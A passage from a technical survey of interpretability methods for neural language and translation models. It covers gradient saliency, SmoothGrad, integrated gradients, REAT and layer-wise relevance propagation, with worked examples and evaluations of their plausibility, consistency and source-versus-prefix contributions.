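They also tested the method on artificial sequences in which the correct answer is known. Each cycle consists of one random token followed by 15 copies of the random token from the previous cycle. The LSTM has to store each random token for a full cycle before it can produce the copies. The singular values for that token fell, then rose as the copies approached, and dropped to a low level once the copies were complete. An LSTM's gradients therefore don't have to decline steadily with distance.

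Singular values still describe small changes to an input. In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) examined the state's contents more directly. They trained separate decoders to recover earlier inputs from the recurrent state, which shows how much of the history is stored there. But a decoder may recover a character that the network never uses, so this method also measures memory rather than reliance.

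### When the gradient fades but the reliance does not

Ismail and colleagues trained an accurate LSTM on artificial time series, but its gradient map was almost blank. They call this effect vanishing saliency and also looked for it in real data. In one experiment, they fed images of handwritten digits to an LSTM one row at a time, and the gradients faded steadily towards the earlier rows.

Ismail and colleagues' most informative experiment used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. The network had to identify which task a person was performing from scans taken during the task, followed by scans from a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so those scans contained no usable information about the task. Yet more than 70 per cent of the inputs ranked in the top tenth by the LSTM's map came from the rest period.

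Removing the top tenth of inputs in the LSTM's own map lowered its accuracy by only 2 per cent. Ismail and colleagues then removed the inputs that ranked highest in the map of an LSTM with attention over all earlier inputs, which lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent. The attention network's map was thus a better guide to what the ordinary LSTM relied on than the ordinary LSTM's own map.

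They explain the fading by deriving an approximate factor by which the gradient shrinks at each step:

∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ ≈ oₜ ⊙ (1 − tanh²(cₜ)) ⊙ fₜ

This probably exaggerates the effect. In the LSTM equations above, the output gate and the slope of the tanh matter only where the network reads the hidden state from the cell. A gradient travelling along the cell state is multiplied by them once, at the end, and by the forget gate alone at every step in between. The forget gate can still make the gradient fade if it stays well below 1, but it could also explain why gradients stayed sizeable over long distances in the LSTMs of Madsen and of Verwimp and colleagues.

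Training affects the fading too. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) repeatedly masked the inputs with the smallest gradients during training and penalised the network if its output changed. They report that this reduced vanishing saliency in recurrent networks. Two LSTMs with the same structure can therefore produce different maps for the same input. The problem also extends beyond recurrent networks. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) compared recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks on artificial time series and found that saliency methods generally did not reliably identify which inputs mattered at which time. The maps improved substantially when the researchers first scored each time step as a whole and then the individual features within it.

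### Splitting the logit into contributions

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, avoided derivatives altogether. Their method, REAT, treats each update of a recurrent network as old content multiplied by a retention factor α, plus new content. It credits each word with the new content at its step, reduced by all the later retention factors. For a class c with output weights W_c, the contribution of word t in a text of T words is

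S(t) = W_c [(hₜ − αₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) ⊙ αₜ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ α_T]

A simple example is a GRU whose state is a single number and whose output weight is 1. The state is 0 at the start, 0.8 after the first word and 0.2 after the second, and the update gate at the second word is 0.5. The gate keeps half of the first word's 0.8, so the first word contributes 0.4. The second word contributes 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the two contributions add up to the final value of 0.2. Using the change in the state at each word would instead give 0.8 and −0.6, which overstates the first word's contribution because it ignores forgetting.

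In a GRU, α is the update gate. An LSTM has no exact equivalent, so Du and colleagues approximate α from its forget and output gates. The contributions would add up to the logit with any choice of α, because the intermediate states cancel in the sum, so a correct total doesn't show that the approximation divides the credit properly among the words. REAT also credits all the new content at a step to the current word, although the network computes that content partly from earlier words.

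Du and colleagues applied REAT to three sentiment classifiers: a GRU, an LSTM and a BiGRU, which combines two GRUs reading in opposite directions. For "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious", the GRU gave a 51.6 per cent probability of positive sentiment and the LSTM gave 96.2 per cent, while the BiGRU gave a 62.7 per cent probability of negative sentiment. In the GRU's map, "fun" and "tedious" had contributions of almost equal size and opposite sign. The LSTM's map had more words with positive contributions, and the BiGRU's had more with negative ones. Some agreement between the maps and the predictions is guaranteed, because the contributions have to add up to the logit.

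Du and colleagues ran a perturbation test, which gives more independent evidence. They took 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the higher attribution from each, and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability.

| Attribution method | GRU | LSTM | BiGRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Gradient × input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
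| REAT without forgetting | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |

REAT has the highest score for every network, though its lead over gradient × input on the GRU is tiny. The test also puts the gradient norm at a disadvantage because Du and colleagues scored each part of a text by adding up its word scores. Norms are never negative, so the longer part tends to get the higher score.

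The gradient norm, which Madsen also uses, achieved 87 per cent of REAT's score on the GRU, 76 per cent on the LSTM and 35 per cent on the BiGRU, so the same measure can be more faithful for one network than for another. If that also holds for networks that complete words, some of the difference between Madsen's GRU and LSTM maps could come from the measure rather than from how the two networks use context. The GRU's higher accuracy when few letters are known does not depend on the measure.

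## Testing gradient heatmaps on LSTM, QRNN and Transformer language models

Du and colleagues found that the same gradient measure can be much more faithful for one recurrent network than for another, but they tested only sentiment classifiers. Ding and Koehn ran a broader test on language models, including a Transformer, in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021). Ding and Koehn had both worked on the 2019 study of word alignment in translation.

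The three models tested were an LSTM with three layers and 162 million weights, a QRNN with four layers and 154 million, and a Transformer with 16 layers and 247 million. A QRNN (quasi-recurrent neural network) computes its gates from a few neighbouring tokens and uses recurrence only to carry the state forward. All three learned to predict the next word on WikiText-103, a corpus of about 100 million words from Wikipedia.

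Ding and Koehn drew maps for each model with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Each method produces one number per embedding dimension, and they combined these numbers into a signed attribution for each word using gradient × input.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, developed the method for image classifiers, whose gradient maps often look speckled. They suspected that this happens because the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. To check, they altered an image in small steps, ending with a version that a person could not distinguish from the original. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably.

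SmoothGrad averages out these fluctuations. It adds random noise to the input n times, computes a gradient map M for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with variance σ²

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 · sin(50x) shows why this can help. It stays within 0.1 of the line y = x, but its derivative, 1 + 5 · cos(50x), ranges from −4 to 6. The derivative is negative at about 44 per cent of points, although the function rises overall. Averaging the derivative over many noisy copies of x, with a noise level of 0.1, gives a value close to 1. With 30 copies, the typical error is still about 0.65.

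Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map for comparison, and they acknowledged that the speckles might reflect what the network really does. Ding and Koehn's study therefore also tests whether the method works outside images. Ding and Koehn used 30 copies and added the noise to the word embeddings.

### Integrated gradients

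Averaging over a small neighbourhood doesn't help when the function is flat throughout that neighbourhood. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x instead. The attribution for input dimension i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the target score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of zero, this is gradient × input with the average gradient along the line in place of the gradient at the input.

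Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate integrated gradients with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is (2 − 0) · ½ = 1.

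The attribution in this example equals the whole change in the output. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness in general:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This provides a check on the computation, because a program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly non-linear. Ding and Koehn used 100 steps.

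A correct total doesn't guarantee a correct division among the inputs. For the function x₁ · x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), the straight-line path assigns ½ to each variable. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ also satisfies completeness, but it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable variables equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and derive the method from four other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these results strengthen the case for the method but notes that each proof fixes the path and the class of permitted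 methods in advance.

### Baselines and paths between tokens

A black image is a valid input to an image model and an intuitive way to represent the absence of content, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding, although they concede it is not a valid input to a text model. They argue that unimportant words tend to acquire short embedding vectors during training, so a vector of length zero represents a word of no importance.

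*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four possible baselines for integrated gradients: zeros, the embedding of the mask token, the embedding of the padding token, and the average of all embeddings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) combines two baselines, two numbers of steps and two target scores (probability or logit), which gives eight versions of the method. Two heatmaps labelled "integrated gradients" may therefore show contributions relative to different baselines.

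A second difficulty is that the points along the path, such as the vector halfway between zero and the embedding of "companies", usually match no token. SmoothGrad's noisy embeddings have the same problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model's training covered the altered inputs that define the attribution. By this definition, neither method is faithful for an ordinary language model.

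*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) bends the path so that its points lie close to real word embeddings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts with evenly spaced points on the straight line and searches for nearby vocabulary words to guide the path. Each word is then realistic, but a sentence with several words moved partway towards a baseline may still be unlike anything in the training data.

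### Testing plausibility with nouns

Ding and Koehn evaluated the maps on plausibility and faithfulness, following Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents the reasoning behind the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that confusing the two can be dangerous. For example, if a judge consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than no explanation.

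The plausibility test uses grammatical agreement, an idea from *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (Poerner, Schütze and Roth, 2018), which applied it to smaller models. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", a language model should predict a plural verb such as "are". Ding and Koehn call the plural noun "companies" a cue because it supports this choice. The singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe" are attractors, which could mislead the model into predicting "is". When the model correctly predicts a plural verb, the map passes if the highest attribution falls on a cue rather than an attractor. When the model wrongly predicts a singular verb, the map passes only if the highest attribution falls on an attractor.

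The choice of verb depends on more than number, though. After "At the polling station people", the phrase "polling station" helps make "vote" likely, but the test would count it as an attractor. To isolate agreement, Ding and Koehn replaced each model's output layer with a probe, a small classifier that predicts only "singular" or "plural" (for pronouns, "masculine" or "feminine"). They trained the probe and left the rest of the network unchanged. Their maps therefore explain the probe's decision, and the results may not hold for maps of the model's choice of a specific word.

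*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* uses contrastive maps to explain why a model predicts one token instead of another. These maps matched known grammatical evidence better than non-contrastive maps did.

Ding and Koehn assembled four sets of test cases:

- **PTB:** 1,448 beginnings of sentences from the Penn Treebank, with a verb as the next word.
- **Syneval:** 6,280 short constructed beginnings such as "the consultant that loves the parents", also followed by a verb.
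- **CoNLL:** 586 passages from documents, usually several hundred words long, followed by a gendered pronoun.
- **Winobias:** 1,000 constructed beginnings such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", also followed by a gendered pronoun. Either gender is possible, so no prediction is wrong.

The CoNLL set was limited to passages in which the last person mentioned does not match the correct pronoun. A map that always highlights the most recent person would therefore fail whenever the model is right and pass whenever the model is wrong.

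The table gives the percentage of cases that passed. A random map would pass about half.

| Model and method | PTB | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 45.2 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 40.3 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 98.4 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 81.6 | 88.8 | 58.5 | 88.1 |
| QRNN, plain gradient | 46.3 | 51.1 | 66.9 | 24.2 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 57.5 | 70.7 | 50.3 | 79.0 |
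| QRNN, integrated gradients | 69.7 | 79.7 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 55.1 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 78.1 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 84.2 | 89.5 | 95.6 | 99.4 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 73.4 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 80.6 |

Both newer methods usually beat the plain gradient by a wide margin. However, SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient for the QRNN on CoNLL, although Ding and Koehn describe the advantage as consistent. The 66.9 per cent reported for that test may be a misprint, because the separate figures for correct and incorrect predictions imply about 61 per cent. SmoothGrad scores lower than the plain gradient with either figure.

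The test counts any noun with the right grammatical number as a cue, so a map can pass even if its highest attribution is not on the verb's subject. In one PTB case, a smaller Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb after "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The subject is "fact", but all three methods gave the highest attribution to "recovery". The maps passed because "recovery" is also singular.

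A map can also fail the test because the model uses unexpected evidence. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text. When they replaced the questions with blanks, the model kept its original answer in 64 per cent of cases. An accurate map of those answers could give the question little weight, and a human judge would probably mark it as wrong.

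### Gradient norm against gradient × input

Ding and Koehn left the gradient norm out of their main results, saying in a footnote that it performed "much worse" in preliminary tests. The figures in their appendix support this only for SmoothGrad, where gradient × input had the higher pass rate in all 12 combinations of model and test set. For the Transformer on CoNLL, it passed 95.6 per cent of tests, against 52.9 per cent for the norm. With the plain gradient, the norm did better in eight of the 12 combinations, including all four for the LSTM.

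Ding and Koehn object to the norm mainly because it has no sign, which means that an attractor that strongly lowers the score, such as "Europe", may outrank the cue. Gradient × input has a sign, but its advantage depends on that sign being correct. In the sine example above, the raw derivative has the wrong sign at almost half of all points. Similar noise in the language models would explain why gradient × input reliably outperformed the norm only with SmoothGrad.

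### Two tests of consistency

Ding and Koehn could not observe the models' reasoning directly, so they used consistency as a stand-in for faithfulness. A change that leaves the model's reasoning intact should not alter the map. They measured how similar two maps were by the Pearson correlation of their attributions, which is 1 if the patterns match exactly apart from scale and offset, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

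To test input consistency, they replaced the nouns in a constructed sentence with others of the same gender or number. For instance, they changed the nun and the son in "The nun bought the son a gift because" to a woman and a boy. To test model consistency, they compared each model with a smaller student model trained by distillation, which means it learned to imitate the larger model's outputs. The LSTM and QRNN students had one layer fewer than their teachers, while the Transformer student had four layers instead of 16.

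The table shows the average correlations for maps that explain the expected prediction, meaning the correct number or gender, or "feminine" in Winobias.

| Model and method | Word swap, Syneval | Word swap, Winobias | Student, PTB | Student, Syneval | Student, CoNLL | Student, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
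| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| QRNN, plain gradient | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
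| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

SmoothGrad was the most consistent method for the Transformer in every column. For the two recurrent networks, integrated gradients was usually the most consistent, and SmoothGrad was often less consistent than the plain gradient.

High plausibility often came with low consistency. SmoothGrad passed 98.4 per cent of the Winobias cases for the LSTM, but the correlation between the teacher's and the student's maps was 0.07. For the QRNN, it passed 79 per cent of the same cases, with a correlation of 0.18 after word swaps. In one of Ding and Koehn's examples, the cue still scored higher than the attractor after the swap, but the attributions of the other words changed. The pass rate depends only on the highest-scoring cue and the highest-scoring attractor, whereas the correlation covers the whole prefix.

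By contrast, the plain gradient on the QRNN produced Winobias maps that were fairly stable under word swaps, at 0.57, but only 24.2 per cent of them passed the plausibility test. Consistency alone is a weak standard, since a method that always highlighted the third word would produce perfectly stable maps and reveal nothing about the model.

The word-swap test also assumes that the model treats the swapped nouns alike. Ju and colleagues, who cite Ding and Koehn's study among others of this type, object that a map may change because the model's reasoning has changed. "Nun" and "woman" are both feminine, but a language model may associate them with different verbs, occupations or contexts. Its yes-or-no output can stay the same despite these differences, so a low correlation could come from maps that accurately reflect an inconsistent model.

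### Does recurrence weaken the signal?

The Transformer's lead was largest on CoNLL, the only set with document-length prefixes, even though the three models predicted the correct gender about equally often there (73.0 per cent of cases for the LSTM, 71.2 for the QRNN and 76.1 for the Transformer). Ding and Koehn therefore conjecture that recurrence weakens the gradient over many steps, while attention gives the Transformer a short path to distant words.

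The SmoothGrad results fit this explanation. The Transformer led the LSTM by 16 percentage points on CoNLL and by one on Winobias, and the LSTM did better on Syneval. The plain gradient results fit it much less well. The plain gradient passed 30.4 per cent of the Syneval cases for the LSTM and 72.3 per cent for the Transformer, a wider gap than on CoNLL, even though Syneval prefixes are only a few words long. The QRNN is also recurrent, yet its plain gradient did about as well on CoNLL as the Transformer's.

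Fading should also shrink an attribution without reversing its sign, and pure noise should produce a pass rate near 50 per cent, far above the LSTM's 28.8 per cent on CoNLL. A bias towards recent words cannot explain the low score either. When the LSTM predicted the wrong gender, the most recently mentioned person had the predicted gender, so a map biased towards recent words should have passed. The plain gradient passed only 34.8 per cent of these cases. The cause remains unclear, but distance is unlikely to be the main one.

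The gradient norms in the appendix are better evidence for the conjecture because they measure only the gradient's size, not its sign. The following table splits the CoNLL pass rates for the plain gradient's norm by whether the model predicted the correct gender.

| Model | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.3 | 63.9 |
| QRNN | 30.9 | 71.6 |
| Transformer | 51.1 | 49.3 |

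Favoring the most recent person lowers the first figure and raises the second. Both recurrent networks show this pattern and the Transformer does not, so gradients in the recurrent networks seem larger for recent words.

An LSTM might still rely more on recent words than a Transformer does, in which case a map that emphasises them would be accurate. Similar accuracy does not rule this out, because two models can be right equally often for different reasons. Always answering "feminine" would be correct in 56 per cent of the CoNLL cases. One way to test this would be to change the gender of a distant person in the text and measure how much each model's prediction changes.

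The almost blank LSTM map that Ismail and colleagues found avoids this ambiguity because they used artificial time series, in which the location of the evidence was known. But recurrence alone may not explain the blank map. When they trained an LSTM with their saliency-guided method, its maps were equally accurate whether the informative features came at early, middle or late steps. With ordinary training, the maps were more accurate the later the features came.

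### What a student model inherits

The model-consistency test rests on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They present it as a premise behind existing work and leave open whether it is valid. In Ding and Koehn's experiment, the student models did not make the same predictions as their teachers. Perplexity rose after distillation from 17.97 to 24.92 for the Transformer, from 37.65 to 41.97 for the LSTM and from 32.12 to 36.54 for the QRNN.

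There is also little reason to expect distillation to preserve the teacher's internal mechanism. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) explains that in ordinary distillation a student learns only from the teacher's outputs and has to find its own way of producing them. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2, a 12-layer Transformer, with its six-layer student DistilGPT-2 on a task that requires continuing a sequence of numbers. Disabling the attention component that detects the numbers reduced the teacher's preference for the correct answer by 33 per cent and the student's by 88 per cent. The student had also merged two of the teacher's components into one and lost another.

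Haskins and Adams nevertheless scored the similarity of the pair's internal mechanisms at 0.95 out of 1. GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77 even though DistilBERT was distilled from a different model, so 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks have identical gradients if they compute the same function for all inputs, however they are built. They call this implementation invariance. If a student matched its teacher at every point in the embedding space, their gradient maps would correlate perfectly even if the two networks had completely different internal mechanisms. A low correlation must therefore come from differences between the functions they compute. Some of these differences are visible in the perplexities. Others may lie between the embeddings of real tokens, where distillation does not force the networks to agree but the shape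 of the function still affects their gradients.

A low correlation between two maps doesn't show which is worse. Integrated gradients passed 79.7 per cent of the Syneval cases for the original QRNN and 98.1 per cent for its student. The student's maps were also more stable under word swaps, with a correlation of 0.73 compared with 0.45 for the original's. The two QRNNs' maps may therefore disagree partly because the student's are better.

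The high correlation for SmoothGrad on the Transformer is more informative, since the maps remained similar even though the student had 4 layers instead of 16 and 61 per cent fewer weights. A Transformer of the student's size trained on text alone would be a useful comparison. Ding and Koehn trained one, with a perplexity of 28.96, but did not include it in the model-consistency results. If its maps resembled the large model's as closely as the student's did, the similarity would come from the architecture and the language data, with little influence from the teacher.

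Ding and Koehn also varied the depth, width and number of attention heads of smaller Transformers. On PTB, integrated gradients tended to work better for deeper models and SmoothGrad for shallower ones, while SmoothGrad's results on CoNLL hardly changed. They found no clear pattern for the other settings and advise testing a method on the exact model under study. That advice matters for current models, which are far larger than their biggest Transformer, with its 247 million weights. However, there is no agreed test, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls evaluating faithfulness an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Many researchers now use perturbation tests instead of measuring consistency, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled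 Retained Information* (2026) adapts these tests to decoder-only models.

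## How much a translation model relies on its source and on its own prefix

The language models that Ding and Koehn tested had only a prefix, but a translation model also has a source sentence. If it relies too heavily on its prefix, it can produce a fluent translation unrelated to the source, which researchers call a hallucination. Li and colleagues' autoencoder heatmap suggested that the source loses influence as the prefix grows. But the gradient norms in such a map don't add up to the target score, so they don't measure each token's share of the prediction. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the shares that the source and prefix contribute to predicting each output token.

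### Dividing a logit among the tokens

Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that did best in Arras and colleagues' test on sentiment sentences. It starts from the target score, here the logit of the token the model ranks highest, and distributes it backwards through the network. Every neuron i in layer l receives a relevance Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, and the total stays the same from layer to layer:

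f(x) = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽¹⁾

Here f(x) is the target score and layer 1 contains the embeddings. A token's attribution is the sum of the relevance of its embedding entries. Dividing by the logit turns the attributions into shares, so at every output step t

R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

At the first step there is no prefix yet, and the source share is 1.

This conservation requirement fixes the total but not how to divide it. For that, Voita and colleagues chose the αβ rule. If neuron j receives the input xᵢ with weight wᵢⱼ, the contribution of that input is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and passes this much relevance from neuron j to input i:

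Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

The terms zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of all positive and all negative contributions to neuron j, respectively. Voita and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0, so only positive contributions count.

In this example, a neuron has a relevance of 1 and three inputs, the first from the source and the other two from the prefix. The example omits the bias because a positive bias would count towards zⱼ⁺ and absorb some of the relevance. The neuron's output is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2.

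| | Input 1 (source) | Input 2 (prefix) | Input 3 (prefix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Contribution | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Relevance with α = 1, β = 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Relevance with α = β = ½ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input, divided by the output | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

All three methods give a total of 1, but the source share is 80, 40 or 200 per cent depending on the method. Voita and colleagues also tried α = β = ½ but rejected it because the heatmaps looked unreasonable. In the example, the minus signs in zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻ cancel, so the input that lowers the output most gets the largest positive relevance, which may explain those heatmaps.

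Ignoring negative evidence keeps every share between 0 and 1, but the shares then don't show how much an input lowers the output. The third input has a relevance of 0, even though removing it would raise the output from 2 to 5. As a result, the two prefix inputs receive 20 per cent of the relevance despite lowering the output when taken together. Changing the third weight from −3 to −1 would double the output but leave the shares unchanged.

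The rule can even miss evidence in favour of a prediction. Suppose a source word switches off a neuron that would otherwise have lowered the logit. The word thereby raises the logit, but the inactive neuron has no relevance to pass back to the word.

*Non-Fluent Synthetic Target-Language Data Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2024) measures the source's contribution without relevance propagation. It randomly perturbs the source embeddings many times, records how much the probability of an output token varies, and normalises the result. Because variance reflects both increases and decreases, the measure includes source words that lower the probability.

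### Softmax, layer normalisation and the encoder

The αβ rule needs a sum of separate contributions, which a softmax does not provide. Nor does layer normalisation, the operation that rescales each vector in a Transformer by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. For these operations, Voita and colleagues used a first-order Taylor expansion with the zero vector as its reference point:

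zᵢⱼ = (1/n) · fⱼ(0) + ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ · xᵢ

The first term divides the output for an all-zero input equally among the n inputs, and the second term is gradient × input. The resulting values then go into the αβ rule as contributions.

For example, a softmax turns the scores 2 and 0 into 0.88 and 0.12. With an all-zero input, the first output would be 0.5, which is split equally so that each score starts with 0.25. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first score is 0.105, and multiplying it by the score of 2 adds 0.21. The second score adds nothing because its value is 0. The contributions are therefore 0.46 and 0.25, which add up to 0.71 instead of 0.88. The αβ rule uses only their proportions, so it assigns 65 per cent of the relevance to the first score and 35 per cent to the second. This rescaling conserves the total relevance however rough the approximation is.

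Plain gradient × input has no such rescaling. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that it violates conservation in attention heads and, more severely, in layer normalisation. Doubling every entry of a vector barely changes the normalised vector, so the gradient × input values for that step add up to almost zero. The paper addresses these violations by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that relevance then no longer passes through the attention weights, so the map leaves out how the model computed them.

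AttnLRP (2024) sends relevance through the softmax but does not conserve it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) defends this, arguing that a softmax can produce a non-zero output from all-zero inputs, as if it had a bias. In image-recognition Transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that this approach retained 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% when attention weights were fixed, although in one model it was better at locating the relevant part of the image. A source share can therefore be interpreted only alongside the rules used to calculate it.

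An encoder-decoder needs one more step because it has two stacks of layers. Every decoder layer receives the encoder's final output through cross-attention, so each one passes some of its relevance to the encoder. Voita and colleagues propagate that relevance back through the encoder to the source tokens. The rest continues down the decoder to the prefix. If each of six decoder layers passed a tenth of the relevance it received to the encoder, the source would end up with 47 per cent and the prefix with 53 per cent.

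### The source share during a translation

Voita and colleagues trained the base Transformer, which has six encoder and six decoder layers, on random subsets of 1 to 30 million sentence pairs from WMT'14 English-French. They averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs. All the pairs in a test set had the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 and 23 tokens, so the averages at each step are comparable. Sentences of 16, 25 and 29 tokens showed the same patterns.

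The source share fell as the translation progressed, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues suggest that as the prefix grows, there is less doubt about which source tokens to use, and fluency matters more. Some of the decline could reflect the growing number of prefix tokens. If every token had an equal share, the source share would fall from 95 per cent at the second output token to 48 per cent at the 23rd.

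*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021) applied the same method to languages with little training data. The source share generally fell here too, but it stayed roughly flat when the target language was English.

Voita and colleagues also used entropy to measure how evenly the relevance was spread. Entropy is low when the model relies mostly on a few tokens. If pᵢ is token i's share of the total source relevance, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Four tokens with equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has 85 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, the entropy is about 0.85 bits.

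The entropy of the source contributions rose over the first two-thirds of the translation and then fell, but it was very high for the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues infer that deciding to finish a sentence requires broad context. The entropy of the prefix contributions rose with the length of the prefix, and they conclude that the model uses longer prefixes. The maximum possible entropy also rises with length, from 1 bit for two tokens to 4 bits for 16, but their conclusion seems reasonable because the entropy would never exceed 1 bit if the model used only the last two tokens.

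### Random prefixes and hallucinations

To test the effect of a misleading prefix, Voita and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of French translations of other source sentences. The source share dropped sharply at every position, even when the random prefix was a single token. The entropy of the source contributions was high and roughly constant. With prefixes the model had generated, the source share was higher than with prefixes from human translations, possibly because the model's translations are simpler and follow the source word order more closely.

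Voita and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model easily falls into a hallucination mode, in which it ignores the source and continues the prefix. But they always explain the top-ranked token, which changes with the prefix. After a random prefix, that token may be a natural continuation of the wrong sentence, in which case a low source share is accurate. The experiment shows how the model responds to an unrelated prefix supplied by someone else, and a hallucination that starts with the model's own output could look different.

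In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested this with the same αβ rule on an English-Chinese Transformer. They misspelled or capitalised random words in the source sentences, or inserted a random token at the beginning. This gave them 2,200 cases in which the model translated the original sentence well but produced an unrelated translation of the altered one. The source share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations.

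The hallucinations also differed from other translations in that their source relevance was concentrated on a few tokens and hardly changed from one output token to the next. Xu and colleagues used these patterns to build a detector. It outperformed detectors based on large pre-trained models when tested on naturally occurring hallucinations that people had labelled.

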